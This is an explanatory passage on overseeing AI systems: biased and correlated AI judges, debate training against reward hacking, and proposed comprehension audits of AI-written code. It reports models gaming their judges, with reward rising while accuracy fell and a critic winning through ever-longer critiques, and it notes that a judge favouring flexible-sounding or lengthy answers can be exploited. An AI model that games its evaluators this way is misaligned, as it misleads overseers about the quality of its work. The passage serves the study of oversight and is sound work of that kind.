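Suppose an agent can write plain designs or ones with extra layers that it describes as flexible. On a ten-point scale, the plain designs deserve 7 on average and the layered ones 6.5. Judges' ratings have a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. After 400 ratings of each kind, the random error in the difference is about 0.14, so the plain designs will almost certainly score higher. Now suppose judges also add a point to anything that sounds flexible. The layered designs then lead by about 0.5, and collecting more ratings only makes the wrong result more certain. An agent trained on these ratings will learn to add layers.

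In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a Gemini model to convince a weaker, fixed AI judge that its answers to mathematics problems were right. The judge voted eight times on each answer, and the researchers averaged the votes. As training went on, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Averaging doesn't help much if the votes share the same errors. If two votes' errors have a correlation of ρ, then K votes are worth this many independent ones:

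$$\text{effective votes} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured correlations of about 0.66 to 0.71 in juries of MiniMax models and above 0.94 in juries of smaller Qwen models. At a correlation of 0.7, eight votes are equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes, and adding more votes can never raise that above 1.43.

Debate helped in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. They also trained the same model to act as a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, and it stayed near its peak instead of falling. In early trials, though, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for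 explanation.

In mathematics, an answer is right or wrong, and a critic can expose the faulty step. In a design debate, a critic could point out that an extra layer serves no planned change, and this might correct a judge who had missed it. Such criticism would help less with a judge who likes flexible-sounding designs, because both sides could learn to describe their designs as flexible. Debate also becomes less dependable as the gap in ability between the overseer and the supervised system grows. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in four games. Debate did best among the methods compared, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised system became stronger.

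### Comprehension audits

All these methods depend on someone understanding the code well enough to give a meaningful verdict. Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs that this is changing in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the amount of code that regular contributors submitted rose by a median of 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for other changes. The drop in comments might partly reflect cleaner code, so it is only indirect evidence that reviewers are paying less attention.

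The proposed remedy, the comprehension audit, resembles an oral examination. Independent auditors choose a piece of work, study it, and call in the people responsible for it at short notice. They must explain the design, the reasons for it and the ways it could fail, without having AI generate their answers. Each important aspect must be understood by at least one of them. If they fail, the lab must pause any release that depends on the work until they have filled the gaps in their understanding.

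Auditors need only a sample. If a fraction f of the work would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is:

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but with a rate of 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. Even 17 passes in a row would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 16%.

An audit would reveal whether a team had accepted the scattered payment program without noticing the five lists, but not whether the team had made the right choice. A developer who could name all five files and explain why the shop needed to open quickly should pass, and so should one who could give equally clear reasons for choosing the central version. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tried the audits in practice and that the grading rules need work.

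Bodkin and colleagues' statement that no frontier lab is documented as using scalable oversight protocols in production fits the other evidence here. Kenton and colleagues' debate training, for example, was a research experiment on mathematics. But whether the statement is true depends on what counts as such a protocol. Bodkin and colleagues themselves report that Anthropic uses automatic reviews to check its agents' code, which is critique in a broad sense, though the final judge need not be a person. Labs may also use unpublished methods.
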